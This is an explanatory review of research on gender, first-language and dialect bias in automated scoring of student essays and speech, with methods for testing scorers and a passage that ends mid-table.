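In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to score automatic transcripts of spoken answers from ELPA21, an English proficiency test. The answers came from 15,000 students in grades 2–3 and 9–12. To detect biases that a scorer shares with its human raters, the researchers compared students who had done equally well in listening, reading and writing.

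In grades 9–12, human raters' scores for nine language groups differed from those of equally proficient Spanish speakers by an average of 0.196 standard deviations. Nearly all the groups scored higher than the Spanish speakers. The average difference was 0.025 standard deviations larger with BERT's scores. BERT did not increase the difference in grades 2–3, and it did not significantly widen gender differences in either grade range.

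BERT had only the transcripts, so a student's accent could not directly affect its scores. The gaps did not shrink, which suggests that they came from the words the students used. This doesn't rule out bias in the human raters, because BERT learned from their scores. If raters marked down students with a certain accent, and those students also tended to use certain phrases, BERT could have learned to mark down the phrases. The gaps might also reflect real differences in skill, since students who read and write equally well may not speak equally well.

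Even the increase of 0.025 may come from the unit of measurement. Noise in human ratings spreads the scores out, which makes a gap smaller in standard deviations. If a fifth of the variance in the human scores were noise, a gap of 0.196 standard deviations would become 0.219 with a scorer that lacked that noise, even though the gap in points stayed the same. Kwako and colleagues found a gap of about 0.221 for BERT.

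### Changing the features directly

The most direct way to test whether a scorer uses group information is to change that information inside the scorer and see whether the score changes. In XLNet's last layer, adding the average difference between other students' features and learners' features to each learner's essay would reveal nothing new. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so learners' average score would rise by exactly the raw gap between the groups. The average difference in features includes any difference in essay quality, so the experiment would again mix quality with group information.

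The tester therefore needs a change that carries group information without affecting quality. Huang and colleagues developed a method that could be adapted for this, though they applied it to rubric criteria, not demographics. They took 26 good answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan, and had a language model make each one worse on a single criterion, such as grammar. Two trained raters, working separately, correctly identified the criterion every time. For each criterion, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's features for the original and worsened answers to get a direction. They then added this direction to the features while the model scored a worsened answer, and measured the change in its expected score.

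For five of the six criteria, adding the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. Adding the direction for a different criterion raised it almost as much, and the matching direction did better by only 0.007 points across all the comparisons. Most of the effect came from something the directions had in common, perhaps a general measure of language quality.

The sixth criterion, relevance of the argument, is an example of information that a model holds but may not use. Its direction was among the most distinct from the others, but adding that direction had no detectable effect on the score.

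To adapt the method to first language, a tester could write pairs of essays with equally serious errors, typical of Spanish speakers in one essay and of Chinese speakers in the other. Human raters who did not know the purpose would have to confirm that the essays in each pair were equally good. The average difference in features between the paired essays would give a direction for first language, which the tester could add to the features of other essays.

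The results for rubric criteria show which controls this test would need. In one check, adding a random direction of the same size lowered scores by about 0.10 points, so a similar drop after adding a "Spanish speaker" direction would be weak evidence that the scorer uses first language. The tester would also have to add a direction for general quality, because if the first-language direction overlapped with it, scores could change because the essay seemed better or worse written. Strong changes can also produce combinations of features that no real essay has, so a large effect shows that the scorer can respond to the information, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

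The evidence for the method comes from fairly small models (at most 10.3 billion parameters) that had not been trained to follow instructions or score essays. Their scores had only a modest median correlation of .41 with human scores, although the seven most accurate models gave similar results. The method also requires access to a model's internal features, so a developer can apply it to a scorer like XLNet, but a teacher who uses GPT-4o through a chat window cannot.

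## Whether scoring errors grow when a model guesses the writer's background correctly

Only OpenAI can probe GPT-4o's internal features, but anyone can ask it to guess a writer's background, ask it separately to score the essay, and check whether the two answers are related. Yang and colleagues did this in 2025 and concluded that GPT-4o makes larger scoring errors for English learners when it correctly identifies them as non-native speakers. A simpler description fits their published figures better, which is that errors were larger on essays GPT-4o took for non-native writing, whether or not the writer was a native speaker.

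### What GPT-4o guessed

The test used 5,592 PERSUADE essays from six writing tasks that students could answer without reading a source text. In separate instructions, the researchers asked GPT-4o to guess the writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and score the essay. GPT-4o could answer "uncertain" for either guess. Each instruction ran in its own session, five times per essay, using paraphrases by Gemini and Claude. The researchers took the majority answer for each guess and the average of the five scores.

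GPT-4o guessed the language background for 99% of the essays but the gender for only 8%. When it guessed, it was right about language 82% of the time and about gender 92% of the time, averaged over the six tasks. The gender guesses were far better than chance, since girls wrote 52% of the essays. The language guesses were less accurate than always answering "native", which would be right 90% of the time because only 561 of the writers were English learners.

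| Writing task | Essays | By English learners | Accuracy of always answering "native" | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 875 | 26 | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 839 | 60 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Cell phones at school | 813 | 32 | 96.1% | 79.4% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 807 | 37 | 95.4% | 75.3% |
| Community service | 760 | 32 | 95.8% | 84.1% |
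| Distance learning | 1,498 | 374 | 75.0% | 86.2% |

GPT-4o beat the base rate only on the distance learning task, where Kwako and Ormerod's probe also identified learners most easily. Yang and colleagues also report a weighted F1 score, which they consider better suited to groups of unequal size, but on the other five tasks, always answering "native" would beat GPT-4o on that measure too.

It fell short on the others because it answered "non-native" far too often. On the first five tasks it made about 770 wrong guesses, although learners wrote only 187 of the essays. Even if it had recognised every learner, only about one in five of its "non-native" answers would have been right.

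Some of the guesses counted as wrong may have been right about the student's first language, because PERSUADE records English learner status but not first language. If GPT-4o detected the influence of Vietnamese in an essay by a student who no longer had that status, the study would have counted its guess as a mistake.

### The interaction between group and guess

Yang and colleagues divided the essays into those with a correct guess and those with an "unreliable" one, meaning wrong or "uncertain". They then fitted a regression to the scoring errors:

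error = a + b × learner + c × correct + d × (learner × correct)

"Learner" is 1 for English learners and 0 for other students, and "correct" is 1 if GPT-4o guessed the language background correctly. The interaction term, d, measures how much more a correct guess changes the error for learners than for other students. Across all six tasks, d was 0.502 points (standard error 0.074). The same term for gender was 0.036 and not statistically significant.

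Learners' average error was 0.34 points larger (c + d) when GPT-4o had recognised them, which is less than 0.502 because c was −0.163. The interaction was significantly positive on three tasks, not significant on two, and significantly negative (−0.490) on the mandatory activities task.

A bigger difficulty is that a correct guess means the essay looked non-native if a learner wrote it, and native if another student did. Suppose a scorer's error is δ larger on every essay that looks non-native, whether or not a learner wrote it. The error is then δ larger for learners when the guess is correct than when it is wrong, and δ smaller for other students, so d is 2δ. The regression would show a large interaction even though the correctness of the guess had no effect on the score.

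Grouping the essays by GPT-4o's guess avoids this. Yang and colleagues don't report the averages below, which are calculated from their published coefficients. The wrong guesses include the few "uncertain" answers.

| Average error, in points | Guessed native: other students | Guessed native: learners | Guessed non-native: other students | Guessed non-native: learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
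| Mandatory activities | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Cell phones | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Grades for activities | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Community service | −0.19 | −0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Distance learning | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| All six tasks | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The distance learning task is the most informative because it includes two thirds of the learners. A "non-native" guess was associated with a scoring error 0.33 points larger for learners and 0.40 points larger for other students. Errors were largest for students GPT-4o had wrongly identified as non-native speakers. Yet the interaction on this task was 0.720, the highest of the six tasks.

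In the bottom row, a "non-native" guess seems to matter more for learners, by 0.18 points (0.34 against 0.16). But that row combines the tasks, and the regression as described has no term for task. The distance learning task had large errors for everyone, and it accounts for 67% of the learners' essays but only 22% of the other students'. If GPT-4o's error depended only on the task, learners' average error in the combined data would still be about 0.22 points larger than other students'. The QWK values are another hint that combining the tasks affects the results, since QWK is .629 for all the essays together but between .456 and .606 for each task.

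Comparing students within each task removes the problem. Averaged over the six tasks, with more weight on the more precise estimates, the extra effect of a "non-native" guess on learners is −0.08 points (standard error 0.07). So there is no good evidence that GPT-4o's errors depended on whether its guess was correct.

#### Small groups

Most of the rows are based on very few learners. If GPT-4o correctly guessed the backgrounds of 13 of the 26 learners who wrote about summer projects, and scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference in mean error between the two groups of 13 has a standard error of 0.24 points. The study could then reliably detect only differences of about 0.66 points or more.

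The published standard errors may also be too small for the smallest groups. On summer projects, GPT-4o guessed gender correctly for only about 53 essays, against roughly 820 in the "unreliable" group. Yet the regression estimates the girls' averages in the two groups with almost the same precision. The researchers weighted some essays heavily to balance the groups, and the software may have counted each of these as many essays, which could explain the similar precision. The two tasks with a significant gender interaction, cell phones and community service, had even fewer correct guesses, so those results are weak evidence.

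### Scored too high or too low

The 2025 paper doesn't state whether these errors raise or lower the score. Some of the averages in its regression are negative, which is impossible for absolute errors, so the errors must be signed. Yang and colleagues subtracted the human score from the machine score in their 2024 comparison of nine scorers. If they did the same here, GPT-4o scored the learners it recognised 0.71 points too high, and the supposed bias was in their favour.

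Other tests of GPT-4o don't show whether a positive error in the 2025 study means a score that was too high or too low. In Johnson and Zhang's test, GPT-4o scored essays well below the human raters. The Hechinger Report notes that 1,221 essays got a 5 from the humans and a 3 from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o scored as severely in the 2025 study, a positive error must mean a score that was too low. But when Burleigh and colleagues gave it example essays, its average scores were close to the human averages. Yang and colleagues also used examples, so their version could have erred in either direction.

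Errors in either direction also have explanations that don't involve the writer's identity. If positive errors mean scores that are too high, GPT-4o's scores may be pulled towards the average. Learners' human scores in PERSUADE average 0.66 points below other students'. If GPT-4o's score rises by only 0.6 points for each human point, its errors will be 0.26 points higher for learners on average, even if it detects nothing about the writers. The regression doesn't include the human score, so it can't separate this effect from a response to language background. If positive errors mean scores that are too low, GPT-4o may penalize mistakes in English more than human raters do.

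### Whether weaker English explains both the guess and the error

The scoring session contained no guess, so the guess cannot have caused the scoring error, but something in the essay could have caused both. GPT-4o might make a similar inference while scoring and apply a different standard to writers who seem non-native. That would affect native speakers it misjudged as well as learners, as in the table. Alternatively, the essays it called non-native may contain more mistakes, and GPT-4o may weigh mistakes differently from the human raters. The table fits both explanations equally well.

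Research on other scorers makes the second explanation plausible. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open models without training them to score essays. The models were often harsher than human raters on grammar and on conventions such as spelling and punctuation. On ELLIPSE, where five of the six traits concern language, their scores averaged between 0.66 and 1.57 points below the human scores on a five-point scale. All the writers in ELLIPSE are English learners, so these gaps could reflect harshness towards learners as well as towards mistakes. The contrast between traits is better evidence, because the scores for every trait come from the same students' essays.

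*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French certification exams, found no bias by language or gender in its fairness analysis, but scoring errors appeared to be related to the number of vocabulary mistakes. We would expect this pattern if scoring errors depend on writers' mistakes rather than their identity. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that two open models gave essays lower scores when the researchers added grammar mistakes without changing the content. In Alghamdi and Alghizzi's review, two of the four studies that tested for this kind of bias found that models scored less proficient learners with a different severity.

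But a tester can't assume that every scorer responds to mistakes. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors to students' answers and found almost no effect on one system's scores until about a third of the characters were wrong, though that assessment was meant to disregard spelling. Yang and colleagues didn't count the mistakes in the essays they studied, so nobody can say how much of GPT-4o's scoring error comes from those mistakes.

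### A design that could separate the explanations

A better study would compare essays of equal quality, with the same number of mistakes, that differ in how non-native they look. An essay with "I am agree" and one with "I could of went" each contain a grammatical mistake, but only the first suggests a Spanish speaker. If human raters give both essays the same score and GPT-4o gives the first a lower one, general harshness towards mistakes is a less likely explanation.

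With enough essays, a researcher could make many such comparisons at once with a regression:

S − H = β₀ + β₁p + β₂L + β₃H + β₄E + an adjustment for each writing task

S and H are again the machine and human scores, and E is the number of mistakes per 100 words. L is 1 for learners and 0 for others, and p is the probability the model assigns to "non-native". A negative β₁ would mean that essays that look more non-native get lower machine scores than others with the same human score and error rate, whether or not a learner wrote them. β₂ would show whether learners get different machine scores from other students whose essays look equally non-native. The human score should come from at least two raters so the researcher can correct for rating noise.

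Replacing "correct" and "unreliable" with p separates what the model inferred from whether the inference was true, and distinguishes a near-certain guess from a marginal one. The share of Yang and colleagues' five runs that answered "non-native" is a rough measure of p. The probabilities that a model assigns to the two answers would be a finer one. A model's stated confidence would be a poor substitute, since it was often unrelated to accuracy in Lee's age-guessing tests. Researchers should check whichever measure they use on separate essays by known learners and non-learners.

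The study should also report how many essays in each group got too high a score and how many too low, because two groups could have the same error rate even if the errors were mostly too high in one and mostly too low in the other. Gayed's model, for example, put 989 of the essays that human raters had rated medium into the wrong band, 721 of them too high and 268 too low.

Sample size may be the hardest requirement to meet. Alghamdi and Alghizzi found a median of 34 people per group in the fairness analyses they reviewed, and Yang and colleagues had about that many learners on most tasks. Earlier calculations put the number needed to detect a gap of 0.10 points at about 420, and a study that also varies p would need more. Such a study would probably have to combine several tasks and recruit learners deliberately.

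The study would need to be repeated on each new model, since GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and models can differ widely. On the same ASAP 2.0 essays, with the full rubric, Kucia and colleagues measured average errors ranging from −0.05 points for one version of Llama to −1.11 for the smaller of two open OpenAI models.

No published study appears to have combined these steps. Gayed comes closest, but he did not ask the model to guess anyone's language or count the mistakes, and his score bands are wide. Even the full design would compare essays by different people, who might differ in ways that neither the human score nor the number of mistakes captures. To rule that out, a study would have to change the identity cue within a single essay.

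## Changing the identity cue while the essay's quality stays the same

Two versions of the same essay can't differ in their writer's skill, schooling or effort. Suppose a tester changes only a cue to the writer's identity. If the average score changes by more than it does when the tester scores unchanged essays twice, the cue caused the change.

The tester can tell the model in the instruction who wrote the essay, or edit the essay so that it reads like the work of someone from another group. The first method leaves the essay unchanged but gives the model information that it would normally have to infer. Editing the text leaves the model to infer the writer's group, as it would in a classroom, but may also make the essay better or worse.

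### Telling the scorer who the student is

In *Implicit bias in large language models*, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 to score identical passages of student writing paired with different descriptions of the student. Naming a race raised scores compared with a control instruction, but scores for "Black" and "White" did not differ significantly. Scores did differ significantly when the descriptions only implied a race. *Racist or just biased?*, a later blog post by Warr, Mishra and Oster, reports that "Black" raised scores while "attended an inner-city school" lowered them. In *BAIS*, Mishra (2023) describes substantial gaps between students labelled as poor or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools.

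Warr, Mishra and Oster suspect, but cannot check, that OpenAI trained the model not to respond in a biased way to a stated race, and that this training did not cover indirect descriptions. But "inner-city school" also suggests poverty and fewer resources, and the model may have lowered scores because of those. Describing Black and White students at both inner-city and wealthy suburban schools would help to separate the effect of race from that of the school.

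Comparing a label with no label is less informative than swapping one label for another, because any mention of race might lead a model to raise everyone's scores. This problem affects *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a study presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents who had taken part in a mental health trial, with and without demographic details and with and without a rubric. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, apparently a fuller account of the same study, reports that adding the details raised scores by 2.22 points out of 100 on average. Without a rubric, scores rose by 1.73 points for White students, 1.75 for Hispanic students and 2.16 for transgender and gender-diverse students. Scores for Black and Asian students did not change significantly.

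The researchers interpret these rises as a possible overcorrection in favour of marginalised groups. The similar rise for White students makes that doubtful. However, 79% of the sample was LGBQ+ and each description listed several characteristics, so another characteristic may have caused the White students' rise. Giving every text each label in turn would have shown which characteristics mattered.

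The study also doesn't show that a rubric protects against labels. Compared with scores given with neither a rubric nor demographic details, scores were 3.04 points lower with a rubric alone and only 0.50 points higher with both. The researchers describe the two effects as offsetting each other, but adding the details to the rubric raised scores by about 3.5 points, more than adding them without a rubric.

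*Feedback or Filtering?* used writing from the same trial, without a rubric, and added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest rise, with an effect size of 1.01. The label may also change which qualities a model rewards. Adding demographic details shifted the three models' explanations from emotional insight towards grammar, structure and clarity.

A tester should score each version in a new session. Warr, Oster and Isaac found that ChatGPT was more likely to show bias when the descriptions changed within a single chat, where the model could compare them. Testing in a single chat is therefore a poor way to estimate the bias in separate sessions, but it resembles a teacher pasting a whole class's essays into one chat with a note about each student.

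#### Feedback on the same essays

The most detailed experiment with stated identities measured written feedback, not scores. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE, half about community service and half about the "face" on Mars. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 commented on each essay in the role of an English teacher. The prompt either had no description of the student or included a one-sentence description, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White."

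The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common under each label. Feedback for students labelled Black contained more words like "powerful" and "excellent" and fewer like "unclear" and "evidence" than feedback on the same essays for students labelled White. For English learners, the models wrote more about spelling and verb tense and less about argument. The models also corrected the English of students labelled Hispanic more often, although that label doesn't indicate how well a student knows English. Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism.

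To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of each label. The English learner words rose from 4.9% of the feedback with no label to 8.7% with the English learner label. The words typical of feedback for Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9% with that label, but they also rose to 1.4% when the student was labeled White, so part of the effect came from mentioning race at all. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them.

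Names alone, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, had smaller and less consistent effects. Tan and colleagues did not ask for scores, and a model could praise an essay warmly without giving it a high score. The changes in feedback still matter, because a student who receives comments only on verb tenses gets no help with a weak argument.

#### A stated label is not an inferred one

These experiments show how a model responds to a stated label. A school that supplies no labels would still need to know what happens when the model infers the writer's group from the essay, which it may do weakly, wrongly or not at all. In the feedback study, stated labels often had effects about ten times as large as those of the students' actual characteristics, so tests that use stated labels can greatly overstate the effect of ordinary clues.

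A test that uses explicit racial labels can also understate a model's bias. If developers have trained the model to respond carefully to the word "Black", equal scores for "Black" and "White" don't rule out a penalty for cues that the training didn't cover. The results for ChatGPT 3.5 fit that possibility.

### Changing one word of the essay

Two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT 3.5 study then tried a cue that a student might plausibly include. In *GenAI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) wrote a short passage in which a seventh grader describes getting ready to study with either "rap" or "classical" music playing. Five models scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale. All five gave the classical version a higher average, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap was statistically significant. When readers objected that classical music has a reputation for helping people study,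 the team repeated the test with "country" in place of "classical".

| Model | Classical minus rap | Country minus rap | Change in the rap average between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.20 | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +1.74 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o | +1.20 | −1.16 | +1.56 |
| Claude Opus | +0.12 | +0.32 | −0.37 |
| Gemini | +0.41 | −1.66 | +0.40 |

If the models were marking down a writer they took to be Black, the country version should have scored higher than the rap version, because people associate country music with White listeners. It did for only two of the five models. The classical version scored higher than the country version for all five, which suggests that the models responded to something about classical music, such as its association with wealth or concentration. The passage is about study habits, so a model could have treated the choice of music as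 part of the content.

The last column shows why small effects should be read with caution. GPT-4o's average score for what was apparently the same rap passage changed by 1.56 points between the two tests, more than the gap between its scores for classical and rap. Testers need to rescore unchanged essays to measure this variation.

Scoring one passage 50 times gives a precise average for that passage but doesn't show how the same word would affect other essays, where it might matter more, less or not at all. A tester who can collect 100 scores would learn more by scoring two versions of each of 50 different essays.

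### Matched texts in two dialects

A dialect can signal a writer's group even if the writer never mentions it. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. For example, the unchanged "be" in "they be similar" marks something that is usually or always true. The second negative in "he didn't do no homework" agrees with the first.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) built a test on this, described in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted an older method from linguistics, in which listeners judge recordings without knowing that the same person is speaking in two dialects. The researchers showed language models short texts in African American English and in standard English, including pairs with the same meaning, and measured how probable the models found various adjectives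 as descriptions of the writer. For each adjective, they averaged over the pairs:

association = average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

A positive value means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The models linked the dialect with negative stereotypes such as "lazy", even though some models described Black people favourably when the instruction named the group. The models were also more likely to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs and to convict them in hypothetical trials. As with ChatGPT 3.5, the bias appeared when race was indicated indirectly but not when it was stated.

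Naming the dialect can increase the bias instead of reducing it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged tweets in the two dialects less equally when the instruction named the dialects. The bias also grew when a model judged both tweets together. Similarly, the differences in ChatGPT's scores appeared more readily within a single chat.

These studies measured judgements of people and tweets, while a model scoring an essay uses a rubric with different questions. But a general model can still pick up a preference for standard English in training. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models frequently ranked texts in African American English below matching texts in mainstream White English.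 The reward models' predictions also matched human preferences less well on the African American English texts, by about 4% on average.

### African American English in scored work

Adding dialect features to an essay usually adds what a writing rubric counts as errors, so a lower score may reflect the rubric rather than the writer's identity. *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment* (Johnson and VanBrackle, 2012) avoided this problem in a study of human raters by comparing different kinds of errors. The essays were identical except for their errors, which were typical of African American English, of people learning English, or of standard English speakers. Raters scored them as part of a writing exam that Georgia required its university students to pass, giving 358 ratings without knowing they were in a study. They were harsher on the African American features and more lenient towards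 the learners' errors.

This is a much better comparison than a clean essay against a flawed one. A scorer trained on those ratings could learn the same preference.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies, led by co-author Jaclyn Ocumpaugh, in which GPT-4 scored essays with and without features of African American English. It reports that GPT-4 was slightly less biased than human raters, and that instructions describing the dialect and asking the model to accept it reduced the bias but did not remove it. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether dialect or bad writing affected scores more. It says in one place that, at low settings for randomness, bad essays scored lower than good ones containing dialect features, and in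 another that GPT reacted more strongly to the dialect than to bad writing.

One experiment used 394 answers to maths questions from schools with many Black students. Each answer contained one of four features common in African American English, and a researcher made a copy with that feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o scored both versions on a scale from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 0.02 points lower than the copies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.09, so the study found no clear penalty for these features.

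Most copies still contained other nonstandard features, which would make any penalty harder to detect. At least one edit also changed the answer's mathematics as well as its dialect. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", meaning that nobody can pay more than $12, and the edited copy said that anyone can. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a study of how models continue a text, partly guards against such problems by testing only pairs that people found natural and on which the model's predictions were stable.

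Siedahmed and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to grade students on their use of the dialect. This instruction raised scores by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the copies. Much of the rise may be unrelated to dialect, because the new instruction also dropped the requirement that a top-scoring answer include a complete explanation. The 0.08-point difference between the two rises is a better estimate of how much the instruction changed the scoring of the dialect feature itself.

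### From an edit to an average change

Jadhav and colleagues, whose grammar edits came up in connection with GPT-4o's errors, also tested informal and non-native phrasing. They wrote 20 model answers to essay questions and made three edited versions of each, trying to keep the content the same. In their examples from mathematics, "boom x = 4" is informal, and "2x is becoming 8" is meant to sound non-native. Two open models scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. Both deducted points anyway:

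| Edit to the essay answers | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same kinds of edit made little difference to scores for mathematics and almost none for programming.

The informal edits to Llama's essay answers make a good worked example. For each answer, the tester subtracts the score of the edited version from the score of the original to get a difference, D. With n answers, the average difference and its standard error are

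D̄ = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Jadhav and colleagues report an average loss of 1.90 points and an effect size of 4.25, which is the average divided by s. So s is 1.90/4.25, or 0.447.

Since the models gave whole-number scores, these two figures leave only two possibilities for the 20 answers: either 19 lost two points and one lost none, or 16 lost two, three lost one and one lost three. The effect size is very large because the losses were so uniform. A typical answer lost two points, not four.

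The standard error is 0.447/√20, or 0.10. For 20 pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.09 standard errors each way:

1.90 ± 2.09 × 0.10 = 1.69 to 2.11

The interval shows how much the average might vary across other answers of the same kind, edited in the same style. It doesn't cover other wordings of the instruction or real students' essays, which vary more than the 20 answers written by one team.

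#### Why pairing helps

The tester must keep the two versions of each essay together in the analysis. If their scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, then

s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

A strong essay tends to score well in both versions, so r is usually high and s is small. In the maths study, the scores of the originals and copies had standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.87. If r were 0.9, the confidence interval would extend about 0.04 points each way. If r were zero, as it would be if the originals and copies came from unrelated students, the interval would extend 0.12 points. The published interval extends 0.11, which suggests that the analysis did not use the pairing. A paired analysis might reveal a small penalty or rule one out.

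Pairing also reduces the number of essays a tester needs. Suppose the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a six-point scale. For an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.10 points, the tester then needs about (2.8 × 0.4/0.10)², or 125 essays, each scored in two versions. An earlier example, which compared different students, needed about 420 essays from the smaller group alone. Because the tester creates the cue, the paired essays don't have to come from a rare group.

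The average, D̄, can be zero even when the cue harms some writers, for example if it raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point. The tester should therefore also check whether individual scores change more after the edit than they do when the scorer sees the same version twice.

#### What the edits changed besides identity

Llama and Qwen had clear instructions to ignore grammar, so the deductions show that they didn't fully follow those instructions. It is less clear that they responded to the writer's apparent identity, because slang can make an argument vaguer and nobody outside the team checked that the edited essays kept their content. The original answers were also polished, so almost any rewriting might have lowered their scores. A paraphrase in equally formal standard English would be a useful control.

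The most relevant comparison is between the two edits. Non-native phrasing lowered Llama's scores by an average of 0.75 points more than grammar errors did, and Qwen's by 0.60 more. The researchers did not make the two edits equally serious, so this difference is not strong evidence of a penalty for seeming non-native. They also did not ask the models to guess the writer's background. A changed guess after an edit would show that the model had registered the cue. Without that change, a steady score doesn't show how the model treats that group.

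A scorer's design may matter as much as its instructions. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, written by two employees of the company that runs the test it studied, used a system built to ignore writing quality. A language model looks for evidence of skills such as collaboration, and a regression then turns that evidence into a score from 1 to 5. Besides adding spelling errors, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rewrite 545 answers at different reading levels. The original answers averaged 3.11, compared with 2.89 for versions at about a third-grade level and 3.22 for versions at about a thirteenth-grade level.

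That is a small change for such different prose, and some of it may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals. The result shows that style can have little effect on a scorer's output. But simple sentences and random typing errors don't clearly signal a first language or a dialect, so the result doesn't show that clear signs of either would have little effect on this scorer.

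### Changing the guess inside the model

Researchers could shift the model's internal features, as described earlier, to change only what it represents about the writer. This would avoid both an artificial label and the damage that edits can do to an essay.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* comes close to this for dialect, though it did not measure scores. It examined six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given a text in African American English, the models tended to continue in standard English, especially after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The researchers identified the layers most responsible and shifted the models' internal features there along a direction that represents dialect. The models then matched the text's dialect more often without further training, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative method.

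However, a dialect direction may control only how the next words sound, so shifting it could leave the model's representation of the writer's race or background unchanged. Huang and colleagues did measure scores, but shifted only features that represented rubric criteria. A tester who combined the two methods would first have to confirm that the shift changes the model's answer when asked who wrote the essay.

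## Deciding which group differences a score should reflect

Scoring matched essays can show that a missing "the" lowers a student's score, but not whether it should. That depends on the construct, the skill the test is meant to measure. A feature of the writing is construct-relevant if it is part of that skill, and a scorer may then respond to it even if it is more common in some groups than others. An examiner has to decide which features are construct-relevant before removing any from the essays, because an edit that prevents an unfair penalty on one test would remove evidence of the measured skill on another.

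Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, show that even a simple check depends on what the score is meant to measure. To test a scorer of style, they suggest adding a few typing errors and confirming that scores barely change. If the scorer is supposed to judge spelling, those errors should affect the score, so the test should replace words with synonyms instead.

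### Three features on three tests

The table applies the same question to three features that often differ between groups.

| Feature | English test for learners | Ninth-grade test of argument writing | Science test with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article errors | Yes, as part of grammar | Only in a grammar score, if the rubric has one | No, unless the error changes the meaning |
| Essay length | Only if the test measures fluency under time pressure | No, though well-developed reasons count | No |
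| Order of the argument | Only if the test covers English academic conventions | Only if readers lose the thread | No, unless the order is part of the answer |

In a science answer, a missing article occasionally changes the meaning. "A few bacteria survived" and "few bacteria survived" report different results. But the missing articles in "we put plant in dark cupboard" don't affect the meaning, so a student who writes that should get full marks for the method.

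A scorer can give too much weight even to a relevant feature. If a rubric averages six equally weighted traits, a student whose article errors lower the grammar score by one point should lose a sixth of a point overall. A scorer that deducts half a point for those errors takes off three times what the rubric justifies.

Length is harder to judge because it predicts scores so well. Debelak and Ziegler note that it can correlate with both human and machine scores, probably in part because students with more to say write more. A scorer that counts words will therefore agree fairly well with human raters, even though length isn't the skill being assessed. To check whether length alone raises the score, a tester can add sentences that only repeat points already in the essay.

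The order of an argument is the most debatable case. Some students learn to give their reasons first and their conclusion last, while many American teachers want the conclusion in the first paragraph. Knowing that convention may be part of what students need on a university entrance test, but on a test of reasoning it is mostly a matter of custom. Students should be told in advance if the rubric requires it. Alghamdi and Alghizzi call differences that are part of the skill being tested construct-relevant cultural variation, and they distinguish them from measurement bias. They also found that language models agree with expert raters better on grammar and vocabulary than on rhetoric, so the models are least dependable on rhetoric, which needs the most judgement.

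A student's group is never part of the skill these tests measure. If Spanish speakers make more article errors on average, a language test can mark down Ana, a Spanish speaker, for the errors she made. There is no reason to lower her score just because her first language makes such errors likely.

### Three standards of fairness, and why they conflict

Once the construct is settled, there are still at least three things "fair" could mean:

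- Equal average scores: the groups have the same average.
- Equal scores for equal quality: essays of the same quality get the same scores on average, whoever wrote them. Statisticians call this separation.
- Equal error rates: the scorer makes a given kind of mistake equally often in each group, such as failing students who deserve to pass.

Take two invented groups of 100 students each, and suppose that we know the true quality of every essay. The pass mark is 3.

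| True quality | Essays in group A | Essays in group B | Scores given, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | always 1 |
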